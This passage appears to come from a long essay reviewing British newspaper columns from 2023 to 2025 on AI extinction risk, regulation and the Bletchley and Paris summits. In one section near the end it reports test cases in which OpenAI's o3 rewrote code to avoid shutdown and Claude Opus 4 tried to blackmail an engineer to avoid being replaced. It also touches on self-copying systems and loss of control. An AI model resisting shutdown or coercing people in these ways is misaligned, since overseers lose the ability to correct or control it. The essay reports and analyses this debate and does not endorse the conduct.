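Goals might also come from training. Developers adjust a model until it gives more of the answers that score well, but they never specify its goals. In this respect training resembles natural selection, which favoured people who had children but produced people who invented contraception. "You don't get what you train for," Yudkowsky and his co-author write in a passage The Spectator quotes.

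A language model has also learned from a great deal of writing by humans, who did evolve, and it can imitate their ambition or fear of death without having inherited either. If a system with access to email acts out a threat, it can harm people whether or not an imitated motive counts as a real one.

The objection still has some force. A very intelligent machine will not necessarily want to dominate others just because intelligent apes do, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why a system would pursue any goal single-mindedly enough to cause it. The chatbots of 2023 mostly answered a question and stopped. But the objection rules out only a desire to dominate as a source of dangerous goals, and Freedland's scenario could happen without that desire.

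### Martin Wolf and Robert Shrimsley in the Financial Times

Sixteen days before Freedland's column, Wolf (2023), the Financial Times's chief economics commentator, had reached a much gloomier conclusion about what governments could do. *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence* opens with Britain's horses, which numbered 3.3 million in 1900 and provided transport, pulling power and cavalry. Machines took over their work, and their number fell by around 75 per cent. Wolf asked whether more intelligent and even more creative machines could make people an outmoded technology too. The threat was supposedly remote, he wrote, "yet this is a matter of belief".

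Wolf's comparison of people to horses is about work, though it sounds like a prediction of extinction. Horses became scarce because their owners had no more use for them and stopped breeding them. Nobody owns people in that way, and Wolf says that, unlike horses, people "will not disappear" and have votes. He never discusses whether AI might kill everyone. Votes would be a poor reassurance against that, because they protect people only while elected governments can carry out their decisions.

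Wolf cited mixed evidence on jobs. The economist David Autor and his co-authors had found that most Americans now work in kinds of job that did not exist before 1940, so new technology does create work, but only when it complements people's jobs. Over the previous four decades, automation had destroyed demand for labour faster than before. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI like ChatGPT might add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the United States and automate 18 per cent of work worldwide. Office staff, lawyers, architects and engineers were the most exposed. Wolf worried about the political consequences of a middle class in decline.

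He thought the effects outside the economy would be larger still. AI might bring "unbribable and rational judges" and better science, but it might also bring perfect fakes, stronger monopolies and almost complete surveillance. He did not try to work out whether the benefits would outweigh the harms, because he thought nobody could.

Wolf expected regulation to fail mainly because AI can change almost everything. A regulator can test a drug because its target, the human body, and its purpose are known. Wolf thought that predicting AI's effects would be like predicting those of the printing press in the 15th century, and that people would not agree on which effects to prevent. Even if some countries did agree, others would carry on. His example was the Chinese empire, which stopped projecting naval power in 1433 and eventually lost to foreign powers that had not stopped. He concluded that humanity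 is "a species of competing Doctor Faustuses", each ready to make almost any bargain for knowledge and power, and that "the AI revolution will roll on".

Wolf's premises are stronger than his conclusion. Nobody foresaw the effects of printing, but governments can prohibit a particular danger without foreseeing everything else. They restrict enriched uranium without a theory of how nuclear physics will change society. The story of 1433 shows what may happen to a country that stops alone. That is a reason to seek an agreement with rivals, which China never did.

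Wolf and Freedland drew on much the same material, including Hinton's resignation and Harari's warnings, and both expected enormous change. They disagreed about whether countries can act together to restrain themselves. Freedland cited cloning and weapons, which most governments could give up without becoming poorer, while Wolf cited printing and sea power, which made their users rich. AI has something in common with both sets of precedents, and it would be much harder to give up than cloning. But Wolf argued that nobody would halt AI, and Freedland mostly wanted to limit it. Both could be right, because countries might agree to limit AI even if none would halt it.

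The paper's weekend magazine treated the subject as comedy. In his June 2023 column, *Don't blame us for AI's threat to humanity, we're just the technologists* (reposted by Today in the Markets), Robert Shrimsley suggested that people who thought their invention might kill everyone could try not inventing it. He wrote that eccentrics in English potting sheds usually realise for themselves that a brilliant machine which might burn down the house is a bad idea. He joked that their mistake was failing to raise several billion pounds and then write to the council asking it to control them. In the last scene, Skynet, the murderous computer from the *Terminator* films, asks the inventors why they carried on, and they reply that they signed a statement.

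Shrimsley allowed for a kinder explanation, that each company feared losing to the others and wanted governments to restrain them all. He doubted that governments would manage it, since the British one was still taking more than 18 months to process asylum seekers. Amid the jokes, he made a fairly serious proposal to slow down at least until developers understood why their chatbots made things up. But the charge of hypocrisy doesn't settle whether the warning is true, because a company can be right that its technology is dangerous even if it keeps building it.

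### John Naughton and Kenan Malik in the Observer

John Naughton, the Observer's technology columnist, had already called the news about Hinton a bombshell in *Careful what you wish for* (Naughton, 2023), which the Guardian Weekly carried on 12 May. He also compared the industry's excitement about chatbots to its earlier enthusiasm for cryptocurrencies. His 4 June column on the extinction statement, *A lawyer may have got ChatGPT to do his research*, started with a New York lawyer who had submitted a list of precedents to a court without knowing that ChatGPT had made them up. The lawyer had even asked the program whether the cases were real and been told that they were.

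Naughton thought the signatories of the statement were more foolish than the lawyer because they believed their technology might threaten humanity's existence and asked governments to regulate it, but went on building it. He argued that they couldn't stop, however senior they were, because they worked for corporations, which he called "the genuinely superintelligent machines" that already rule us. He compared corporations to Nick Bostrom's paper-clip maker because they pursue a single objective, shareholder value, whatever happens to people.

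This explains the race at least as well as Hogarth's account of the leaders' ambitions, and it applies even to decent employees. But it oversimplifies the case of OpenAI, where a six-member board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, according to the November 2023 issue of *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from the campaign group Connected by Data. A company may also have reasons to avoid killing its customers. If corporations can relentlessly pursue a goal and resist anyone who gets in the way without evolved instincts, as Naughton's account implies, a machine might do the same. He does not mention this possibility, and he dismisses today's chatbots as "stochastic parrots" that only predict the next word.

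A week later, on 11 June, Kenan Malik answered the same question differently in an Observer column headlined "Fantasy fears about AI are obscuring how we already abuse machine intelligence". The version on his website, *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines* (Malik, 2023), tells the story of Randal Quran Reid, a young black man whom police arrested in Georgia for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The warrants relied on a false match by facial recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail while his family paid for lawyers in two states.

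Malik thought the signatories were exaggerating. He said that presenting their products as super-powerful flattered them and helped their profits, when ChatGPT was only very good at "cutting and pasting text" and AGI was a long way off. He argued that the fantasy hid both real harm and the people responsible for it. Humans wrote the software that picked out Reid, trusted it, and concealed its role in the warrants. Malik called the habit of blaming machines for such decisions "moral outsourcing", a phrase he took from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury.

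The Reid case is powerful, and no columnist who wrote about extinction in 2023 had as concrete an example, but it is not evidence against extinction risk. Moral outsourcing would be just as wrong with extinction risk, since people decide to build dangerous systems too, and Hogarth had named some of those people. The real disagreement is over Malik's remark that there is no machine without a human, "and nor is there likely to be". Loss of control means such a machine, and he thought one unlikely because the chatbots of 2023 were not clever. That reasoning is much weaker now that AI helps to do AI research.

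Malik also thought that dystopian fears made people fatalistic, but his fellow columnists' writing doesn't support this. Freedland was the most frightened of them and the most insistent that governments should act, while Wolf, who was the most resigned, never discussed extinction.

### Two Oxford professors in the Sunday Times

James Ball argued against the pause letter in The Sunday Times on 2 April 2023, in an article headlined "We're in an AI race, banning it would be foolish". On 7 May, the newspaper published *Time is running out: six ways to contain AI*, a guest article by John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

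The professors began with a survey in which half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent risk that the technology would cause human extinction. The figure seems to come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Most of the researchers the group approached did not reply. The professors wrote that a cynic might wonder why these people had not all left their jobs, and then Hinton, one of them, left his.

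The professors' first piece of advice was nevertheless "Don't fall prey to the doom-mongers". They wanted readers to take the experts' fears seriously but to remember that experts, like other people, enjoy predicting doom, feel awe at powerful technology and overrate the importance of their own field. AI scientists also disagreed about AGI. Some thought it was very close, while others recalled the failed predictions about self-driving cars and expected decades of research. But the professors accepted without reservation the scientists' admission that they often cannot see how their systems reach their results.

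These are fair reasons to discount the experts' estimates, but the professors do not say by how much. Even a 1 per cent risk, instead of 10, would be a terrible one to take with everyone's life. The same biases can also produce complacency, since inventors in awe of their technology may trust it, and specialists in AI ethics may overrate ethics. One reader commented under the article that if an asteroid had a 10 per cent chance of causing an extinction-level event, humanity would be pulling together to find a solution. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

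Tasioulas and Shadbolt were cautious about regulation. They pointed out that there is no separate "law of the horse", despite the importance of horses in history, and thought existing law could deal with much of AI by holding its users, makers or sellers responsible. This works for an injury or an unfair dismissal, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to hold responsible. They also criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell for reducing ethics to satisfying human preferences, since some preferences are racist or rest on false beliefs. They wanted informed citizens to decide instead of technical experts, and their model was Taiwan, where they reported that 80 per cent of the discussions on a government platform had led to action.

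They sounded more alarmed in their fifth proposal than in their first. They called for a truce in the AI arms race and a global system comparable to nuclear arms control. They argued that a country that slowed down on ethical grounds might give its less scrupulous rivals a devastating advantage, so democracies should agree on common guidelines first and then see how far they had to dilute them to bring in China, which meant "giving up on the best to avoid the very worst". Three days later, Wolf cited the same rivalry as a reason to expect no action.

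Some readers were unimpressed, and one summed up the article as "don't regulate us, everything will be fine, honest". That summary is unfair, because the article's two writers had just asked for an international treaty.

### The Telegraph's sceptic, writing elsewhere

Searches found no 2023 column on AI catastrophe by Andrew Orlowski, Allister Heath or Ambrose Evans-Pritchard in the Telegraph, or by Will Hutton in the Observer. Orlowski, a weekly Telegraph columnist, did set out his views on AI that year in the online magazine Spiked. In *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is*, published in March before the pause letter, Orlowski (2023) argued that politicians speculated about AI because they could not control the borders, fix public services or build anything.

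He returned to the theme in December, looking back on the year of the summit. In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, Orlowski (2023) called the fear of killer AI "a bit like QAnon for posh people", after the American conspiracy theory. He said that the government's 2021 AI strategy had given existential risk three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages, and that the technology had not become a menace since. He attributed the new concern to the influence of wealthy effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They had put some $500 million into the subject. A Whitehall insider told him that questioning the new consensus could end a career.

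Orlowski's account of the money helps explain why ministers heard one worry so often, but it cannot show that the worry is mistaken. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had made their careers in AI research long before effective altruists took an interest in it. Orlowski also objects that the technology doesn't exist, but the same was true of the atomic bomb when physicists first warned about it.

Shrimsley was sometimes careless about what his targets had said. He mocked the Conservative MP Katherine Fletcher for imagining a machine that could copy itself but could not survive being unplugged. Fletcher had talked about "pulling every server out of the wall", and a self-copying program is hard to stop because it is difficult to find every server it runs on. Shrimsley also wrote that Matt Clifford, an adviser to Rishi Sunak, had warned that we had "two years to save the world", a line from the front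 page of the Times. Clifford's own words, which Shrimsley also quoted, were milder. He said that within two years AI could pose threats that might "kill many humans, not all humans". Clifford was warning of a catastrophe short of extinction, and he called for calm over the way some of his remarks had been represented, according to the June issue of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023).

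### The week of the summit

When delegates met at Bletchley Park, The Guardian was more willing to discuss the end of the world in its leader than most of its rivals' columnists had been. The paper compared AI with nuclear energy, including in carrying "a credible risk of existential calamity", and in the headline it called the threat too grave for Sunak's light-touch approach. It complained that he was hesitating over problems that Washington and Brussels were already dealing with.

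William Hague, the former Conservative leader and foreign secretary, wrote his Times column that week about AI and extremism. The text could not be found, but the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023), a research centre in Cambridge, wrote on Thursday 2 November that it had appeared "earlier this week", so it came out on or after Monday 30 October. The centre's director, Gina Neff, replied in a letter to the Times that wiping personal data would not be enough to keep people safe online, and that independent researchers needed access to the platforms' data. Without that access, she argued, regulators would be asking the companies to "mark their own homework".

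Extremists' use of AI is a form of misuse, and a column about it need not imply any view on extinction. Hague's column about keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and pathogens would be better evidence of his opinion, but searches found neither its text nor its date. He had taken an interest in AI before the summit. He and Tony Blair had put their names to a report on it, and one of its lead authors, James Phillips, discussed the existential threat with Yudkowsky in July 2023. *Should we fear AI?* (Phillips and Yudkowsky 2023) contains an edited transcript of their discussion.

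The first verdicts after the summit were kinder to Sunak than the Guardian's leader had been. The paper's newsletter *Has the UK cracked the code on AI safety?* (2023) described his "vanity jamboree" as a success. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was behind the pause letter, told the newsletter that the summit had made him more optimistic, though he still thought that people who rushed to build machines much smarter than themselves would probably get wiped out. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow, had feared that existential risk would crowd out current problems, the distraction Malik had complained about in June. She was pleased that the declaration covered both.

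The Financial Times welcomed this turn to more mundane matters under the headline "In AI, focus on technocrats not terminators", which Connected by Data listed in its round-up of the coverage. The Guardian warned in a headline that Sunak's plan had "no teeth" and that big technology companies were ready to exploit it. The Observer ran the headline "AI is not the problem, prime minister – the corporations that control it are". Naughton had argued more or less the same thing in June.

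## After the summit, November 2023 to December 2025

Fifteen days after the Bletchley Park summit ended, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, according to a Financial Times news report, *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley* (reposted by Today in the Markets). Within three days, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to the company and was pressing for Altman's return. He got his job back on 21 November.

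Three of the four directors who had removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive left the board. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had connections to effective altruism. The third, Ilya Sutskever, led the company's work on preventing a future superintelligence from subjugating people or wiping them out.

### The OpenAI crisis as a test of self-restraint

In June 2023, John Naughton had argued that people who work for a corporation cannot stop it, however worried they are. OpenAI's founders had tried to avoid this problem by giving a non-profit board control of the commercial business, so that it could put safety ahead of revenue. When the directors used that power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, he was reinstated within a week. The philosopher Toby Ord told the Financial Times that the board had the power "on paper", but that much of it seemed to lie with Altman, the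 employees and Microsoft.

It is much less clear that the directors acted out of fear of AI. They had not explained their reasons, and the newspaper's evidence was circumstantial. Toner had recently co-written a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without detailed safety testing. The crisis is therefore good evidence about self-regulation but not about extinction risk.

The Financial Times also ran a guest essay that week, *The 'AI doomers' have lost this battle* (reposted by Today in the Markets). The paper described the writer only as "a technology analyst". He is almost certainly Benedict Evans, because a later essay by a writer described the same way (also on Today in the Markets) opens with the same family story as Evans's *Ways to think about AGI*.

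Many people in the technology business thought that Altman warned about AGI so that governments would ban his competitors. Evans thought the fear was sincere and explained the crisis, in which one group of careful people who wanted to slow down had tried to overthrow another group who wanted to speed up. He expected the failed coup to backfire. Hundreds of companies that had built products on OpenAI's models were now looking for alternatives, including open-source projects that nobody controls, so AI would advance faster and in more places.

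Evans was less convincing about the risk itself. He wrote that the Apollo engineers knew how far away the moon was and how much thrust their rocket had, but nobody knows how far away AGI is or whether language models can get there. Worrying about AGI, he suggested, might be like watching a biplane in the 1920s and fearing it would go into orbit. He concluded that whether such ignorance is a reason to worry depends on one's instincts about risk, and that there is no right answer.

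But the size of the possible loss matters as well as instinct. A biplane that reached orbit would kill only its pilot. Ian Hogarth had started from the same ignorance in April and taken it as a reason to wait. Evans ended by saying that the doomers on the board "did not know how power works". That is fair, and it is a reason not to make them the guardians of a dangerous technology, but it doesn't show whether the technology is dangerous.

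### Kenan Malik asks whose values

Kenan Malik thought the week's events at OpenAI were closer to *Fawlty Towers* than to *Succession*. His Observer column of 26 November, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* (Malik 2023), described founders who saw themselves as exceptional people conquering the future and were deeply pessimistic about everyone else. Soon after OpenAI began, Altman had told the New Yorker that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and Israeli army gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to. One of the researchers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic later estimated a 20 per cent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade.

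As in June, Malik thought this alarm came from an inflated idea of what AI could do. This time he quoted Grady Booch, a chief scientist at IBM, who said that AGI would not happen even "in the lifetime of your children's children".

The more original part of the column is about alignment. Those who expect AGI soon want to protect people by making sure that AI is "aligned with human values and follows human intent". Malik asked what human values are, who defines them, and what happens when they clash. Britain had just passed the Online Safety Act, whose supporters cared more about protecting users from harm than about free speech or privacy, while its opponents had the opposite priorities. A company that says it has aligned its system with human values has taken a side in disputes like this one without admitting it.

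He then turned the word against its users, arguing that algorithms discriminate against minorities "precisely because they are aligned to human values". They learn from records of a world full of discrimination and reproduce it in policing, health care and recruitment. He concluded that people should fear the power a few already hold over the majority, which technology helps them keep. The powerful have an interest in describing social problems as technological ones and in placing them in the future.

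Malik is right that "human values" is a vague phrase that hides a political choice. But he hardly discusses the second half of the definition he quotes, which is about following human intent. Deciding what a system should do is a separate problem from getting it to do that. If a hospital buys software to rank patients by need and it ranks black patients too low, the software is not doing what the hospital asked for. It has copied a pattern in the data that nobody chose. This is a small failure of alignment in the engineers' sense, so Malik's best example supports the people he is criticising.

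The dispute over values does not make loss of control less likely. Supporters and opponents of the Online Safety Act would both lose if a powerful system obeyed neither, so both would want to be able to switch it off, whatever else they wanted it to do. Malik's answer was that machines exercising power over humans is "speculation unwarranted by current developments". That is a claim about the technology of November 2023, and the argument about values does not support it.

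Malik's worry about the powerful becomes more serious if alignment works, because an obedient superintelligence would do what its owner wanted, and the owner might be Altman. People who fear loss of control therefore still need an answer to his question.

### The Egbert manoeuvre

Malik returned to the subject in his Observer column of 10 March 2024, *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, 2024), after Elon Musk sued OpenAI for putting profit ahead of the public good. He compared the AI debate to H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic bombs thirty years before the Manhattan Project. In the novel, the bombs destroy civilisation and an unelected world government brings peace. King Egbert of England explains that the governed "will show their consent by silence", and Wells, who thought the common man a fool in public affairs, seems to approve.

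Malik used the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for declaring a technology so dangerous that only a select few can control it, and so putting it beyond democratic pressure. OpenAI had kept the workings of its models secret, and Sutskever had defended this as a way to keep them from people who would use them to do harm. Emails that OpenAI published in reply to Musk's lawsuit showed that the secrecy was not a late response to a threat. Years earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that the company should become less open as AI developed and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk had replied "Yup".

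The emails are strong evidence against Musk's pose as a defender of openness. They are weaker evidence that the fear is a pretext, because people who had always believed AGI would be dangerous would also have planned from the start to keep it secret.

Malik's charge seems to fit Hogarth's Island, a sealed laboratory with a monopoly on God-like AI. But Hogarth proposed it because he was angry about the lack of democratic oversight, which Malik also criticises. The charge fits Hogarth's proposal for public hearings less well, because they would expose the companies to more scrutiny.

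Malik passes over a danger of openness. If a model can help someone make a weapon, publishing it gives that help to anyone who downloads it. In 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether making AI available to everybody would empower a Dr Evil. Altman replied that things would be worse if only a few people had the technology. Malik uses this exchange to show that the companies have become the few. He ends by saying that the problem is "not just Dr Evil" but also those who hide behind the fear of him, which concedes that Dr Evil is part of the problem. Regulators could inspect a model without it being published, and that would deal with much of Malik's objection to secrecy.

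Malik wrote at length about AI catastrophe in June 2023, November 2023 and March 2024. In all three columns his case depends heavily on the limits of the chatbots of the time. In March he described Anthropic's new Claude 3 in almost the same words he had used for ChatGPT in November, writing both times that such systems have "negligible understanding of the real world". He never said what a machine would have to do to change his mind, so it is hard to know how long he expected the argument to hold.

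### Seoul, an election and a promised bill

The second AI summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, and Britain held a general election six weeks later. Searches found no newspaper column about AI catastrophe for either occasion. One or two searches each for William Hague, James Marriott, Matthew Syed, John Naughton, Camilla Cavendish and Ambrose Evans-Pritchard also found none from the two years after Bletchley. The searches were few and several of these writers publish behind paywalls, so such columns may well exist.

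The nearest thing from that spring is Evans's *Ways to think about AGI*, which he posted on his own site on 4 May. It begins with a science fiction story that his grandfather published in 1946 under the name Murray Leinster. Every home has a computer connected to a global network, and one of them, Joe, starts giving helpful answers to any request, including how to make an undetectable poison or rob a bank. People panic until they work out what to unplug, which makes the story a comforting one. It is also a good early account of misuse, since Joe has no goals of its own and the danger comes from what people ask.

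Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. That December, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), whose writer refers to the Labour government as "we", argued that such a law was compatible with ministers' enthusiasm for growth. The article distinguished the AI the government wants, which people can use as a tool to make services more efficient or find new medicines, from the autonomous systems the leading companies are trying to build, which would outcompete people at most intellectual and economic work. On this view, a minister could support the tools and regulate the autonomous systems.

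This is clever politics, and Hogarth had drawn a similar line between narrow and God-like AI. But the line is hard to apply in practice, because the same general model may answer a civil servant's letters and write software for its own successor. A law would have to define superintelligence by what a system can do or by how a company trains it, and either definition would cover some useful products.

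*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, attributes commentators' loss of interest to familiarity, as people began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead argues that a backlash became inevitable because some of the least sensible people dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction. By 2025 and 2026, he writes, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions.

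Amodei runs a company that profits from those opportunities, though he also warns about the risks. His account fits American politics better than British columns, where Freedland was worried and Malik sceptical even though both are left-wing. A simpler explanation may be enough for Britain, where the government hosted the world's first summit on the subject in 2023 and political columnists had an election to write about in 2024.

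### Martin Wolf after Davos and DeepSeek

Martin Wolf, who had compared people to horses in May 2023, wrote about AI again after the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Participants had discussed DeepSeek at length, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised investors. Wolf was not surprised. In *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think*, Wolf (2025) wrote that knowledge spreads and that no country would monopolise this technology. His argument counted against the hope, which Hogarth held, that American restrictions on chips would give the West time to slow down.

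Wolf took his question from Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century philosopher, who wrote that man is a feeble reed, "but he is a thinking reed". If computers can think, people may no longer be unique in the one ability that let them dominate the planet. Wolf had listened to two men building such computers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said its AlphaFold program had predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. Working out one structure can take a student an entire PhD, so this would have been a billion years of work. Hassabis's method could give medicine the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five or ten. Dario Amodei spoke of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre".

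Wolf doubted claims of AI genius and proposed testing whether an AI given only the physics known in 1906 could produce Einstein's general theory of relativity. This is a good test because it requires a new idea and Wolf specified in advance what would count as success, which Malik never did. But the bar is far too high for judging danger, because hardly any human could pass, and a murderer could use a pathogen without being able to.

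He then listed the difficulties that success might cause. Demand could collapse for workers trained to do routine mental work. Wealth might become so concentrated that society resembled "techno-feudalism". New treatments might raise the cost of health care, and people might have to get used to living alongside their great-great-grandparents. He also raised "big risks" as questions, asking how to control AI's use by hostile states, terrorists and mass murderers, what moral judgements to leave to machines in war, and how freedom could survive surveillance and fakes.

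Nearly all of these are about people misusing AI. Wolf raises loss of control only at the end, and indirectly, through Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humanity has fought a successful holy war against thinking machines. He quotes a complaint that the machines had usurped people's sense of beauty and their "necessary selfdom". Humans in this story have let machines make judgments for them. Wolf thinks Herbert's concern "might prove wise", but describes himself as realistic and says AI is "out of Pandora's Box".

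The image of the box makes the matter look more settled than it is. Today's models are certainly out of the box, and DeepSeek showed how quickly others can copy them, but nobody had built superintelligence by January 2025. Like Wolf's example of the Chinese navy in 2023, DeepSeek's success is an argument against stopping alone, not against an agreement to stop together.

Wolf thought such an agreement unlikely. Hassabis wanted effective global limits on the use of AI, but international cooperation had broken down, and America and China have different views on how to use the technology. That is a strong reason to expect no treaty on surveillance, since the two governments may disagree about whether it is a crime or a public service. It is a weaker reason to expect no treaty on loss of control, since neither government wants a system that ignores its orders. The Americans and the Soviets signed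 treaties on nuclear weapons even though they disagreed about almost everything. Wolf treats AI's risks mainly as questions of use, so he leaves out loss of control, the risk on which rivals have most in common.

### A conversation that left extinction out

Wolf discussed AI at greater length with the American economist Paul Krugman on 20 June 2025, in a recording that Krugman published as *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*. Wolf began by asking Krugman what excited and disturbed him about the technology. They talked about jobs, inequality and hype, and neither mentioned extinction.

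Krugman was the more sceptical. He described AI as perhaps no more than "souped-up autocorrect", then admitted that many well-paid people do souped-up autocorrect for a living. Economists have predicted mass unemployment from machines since David Ricardo, two centuries ago, and it has never really happened. Electricity took about 40 years to transform factories because their owners had to rebuild them. Krugman saw companies rushing to install AI before anyone had proved it useful. Amazon had announced that AI would let it shed many workers, but most of its 1.1 million staff move goods around warehouses, and he could not see how ChatGPT would do that. He wondered whether the rush was like the period when companies added "blockchain" to their names.

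Wolf, playing devil's advocate, returned to an argument like his earlier one about horses. If machines do most analytical work, he said, a large part of the labour force might be worth little more than subsistence to employers, because "we don't really want them for anything". He worried about the political effects of a generation of graduates who had expected a better life. Job openings for new graduates had fallen abruptly in the United States, though Krugman could not tell whether AI or the new tariffs had caused this. He also thought AI might make incomes more equal, since computers would replace people who work with symbols before they replaced plumbers.

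Both men reason from precedent, which may explain the omission. They draw on power looms, electric motors and coal, an industry in which American output was higher in 2000 than in the 1940s with 85 per cent fewer miners. "It just hasn't happened before," Krugman said of a world where workers are unwanted. Two centuries of wrong predictions are a sensible reason to doubt another prediction of mass unemployment, but the same reasoning is useless for extinction because humans could have no record of their own extinction.

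They came close to the subject once, when Wolf imagined that people might prefer computers as judges because a computer's rulings would not change between morning and afternoon. He then supposed that people might "rather our president were a computer", and moved straight on to employment. A country that handed its courts and government to machines would have gone a long way towards losing control without any machine rebelling, and it might find it hard to regain that control.

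Krugman finally appealed to uncertainty, saying that whatever he wanted to believe about AI's economic effects, he could easily find an expert who believed it. That is an honest reason for refusing to forecast productivity. But when some experts say the technology might kill everyone, disagreement among experts is a reason to ask how large the risk is. Two good economists with an hour to talk could have had an interesting discussion about how much to spend on reducing it.

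### From Paris to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The French government called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, criticised the summit for "boosterism" when it should have reckoned with AGI. Brookings also noted that policymakers had moved away from existential risk. Later that month the British government removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. The former technology minister Damian Collins, writing in the weekly New World in *What happened at the AI summit in Paris?*, saw the summit as a contest between America and the European Union in which Britain risked looking irrelevant.

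In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford noted that many people now considered AI safety obsolete, and warned them against reading too much into one meeting. He expected the consensus about AI to change again in 2026 because it had changed every year since 2022.

In *I Met the 'Godfathers of AI' in Paris*, published on 14 February, Alexander Hurst (2025), a Guardian columnist on European affairs, found experts split between those who feared what AGI might do and those concerned with the harm AI was already doing to society and the environment. Both groups gave him dire warnings. Thornhill had described nearly the same two camps in April 2023, and they apparently remained divided two years later, although models had become much more capable.

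In the spring of 2025, "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence within about two years. A search found no British column about it. The press digest The Week covered it in *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, beginning with a Wall Street Journal article about how two AI models had behaved in tests. OpenAI's o3 had rewritten code to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail the lead engineer after reading fictitious emails which revealed that he was having an affair and that engineers would soon replace the model.

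Researchers had set up these situations, and nobody was harmed. But they are the sort of "current developments" that Malik had said were missing in November 2023, and a columnist who believed that machines have no motives would have had to explain them. In July the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined *Yes, AI is getting scarier* (2025), prompted by a CNN report that Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network, had "gone Nazi". The writer wondered why they still wanted reassurance from a "loveless machine".

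*Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work* (2025), a Financial Times column that the Irish Times reprinted on 10 October, devotes one paragraph to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that September. The columnist reports that a rogue superintelligence might threaten humanity's existence, says that the book's title "pretty much sums up the argument", and then turns to people who doubt that AGI is near. One of them, an unnamed top researcher, thinks the field is still "a few conceptual breakthroughs" short of AGI. An unnamed founder had told Thornhill much the same in April 2023, and Thornhill may well have written this column too.

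Its main argument is that companies should stop chasing AGI, which nobody can define, and build systems for specific purposes. Even Altman, who had signed $1 trillion of deals for computing power that year, conceded that AGI was not a "super-useful term". The philosopher Shannon Vallor told a conference the columnist attended that people should stop asking whether a machine is intelligent and ask what it does. Alan Kay, an 85-year-old computing pioneer, said that AI had helped detect his cancer. He also thought that software engineers should have a duty of care like that of bridge builders, and passed on a colleague's advice to "start the genies off in bottles and keep them there".

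This is sound advice, and it is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's position than the columnist seems to notice. They also want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence and complain that developers do not understand the models they make. The columnist never says where their reasoning goes wrong, and relies on the survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers doubted that current methods would produce AGI. That result is about when and how AGI might come. In a larger survey, published in 2024, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think that AGI needs a new method and still fear what happens when somebody finds one.

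Columnists had a fair reason to be wary of Yudkowsky, who once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The best evidence of the Times's coverage in these months comes from Leighton Woodhouse, a freelance journalist who had reported on AI for the paper. In *The Slow Way*, Woodhouse listed signs that the boom was ending: OpenAI's latest model had disappointed people, Meta was shrinking its AI division, and researchers at MIT had found that 95 per cent of companies got no return on their AI investments. He added that the next breakthrough might still come soon and that it was "not crazy to contemplate worst case scenarios".

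### Rafael Behr and the bubble

By the end of 2025, doubts about AI were increasingly about money. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), an academic critique of "AI 2027" and of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats the fear of superintelligence as a speculative hypothesis amplified by an investment bubble. On this view, investors have put trillions into hardware that quickly loses its value, and talk of all-powerful machines distracts from how little revenue the hardware brings in.

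Rafael Behr, a political columnist at the Guardian, expected nearly the opposite effect. He wrote at the turn of 2026 that the bursting of the bubble would reopen the question of AI's risks and how to regulate them. There is some sense in this, because a government desperate for growth will hesitate to annoy AI companies while their shares are rising, and would have less to lose after a crash. The 2008 financial crisis did lead to stricter rules for banks.

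But the crash of 2008 exposed the danger that the new rules addressed, whereas a crash in AI shares would show only that investors had paid too much. It would not show that the technology was hype or needed no regulation, though voters might conclude both. Thousands of British investors lost money when the railway bubble burst in the 1840s, but the trains kept running and still had accidents.

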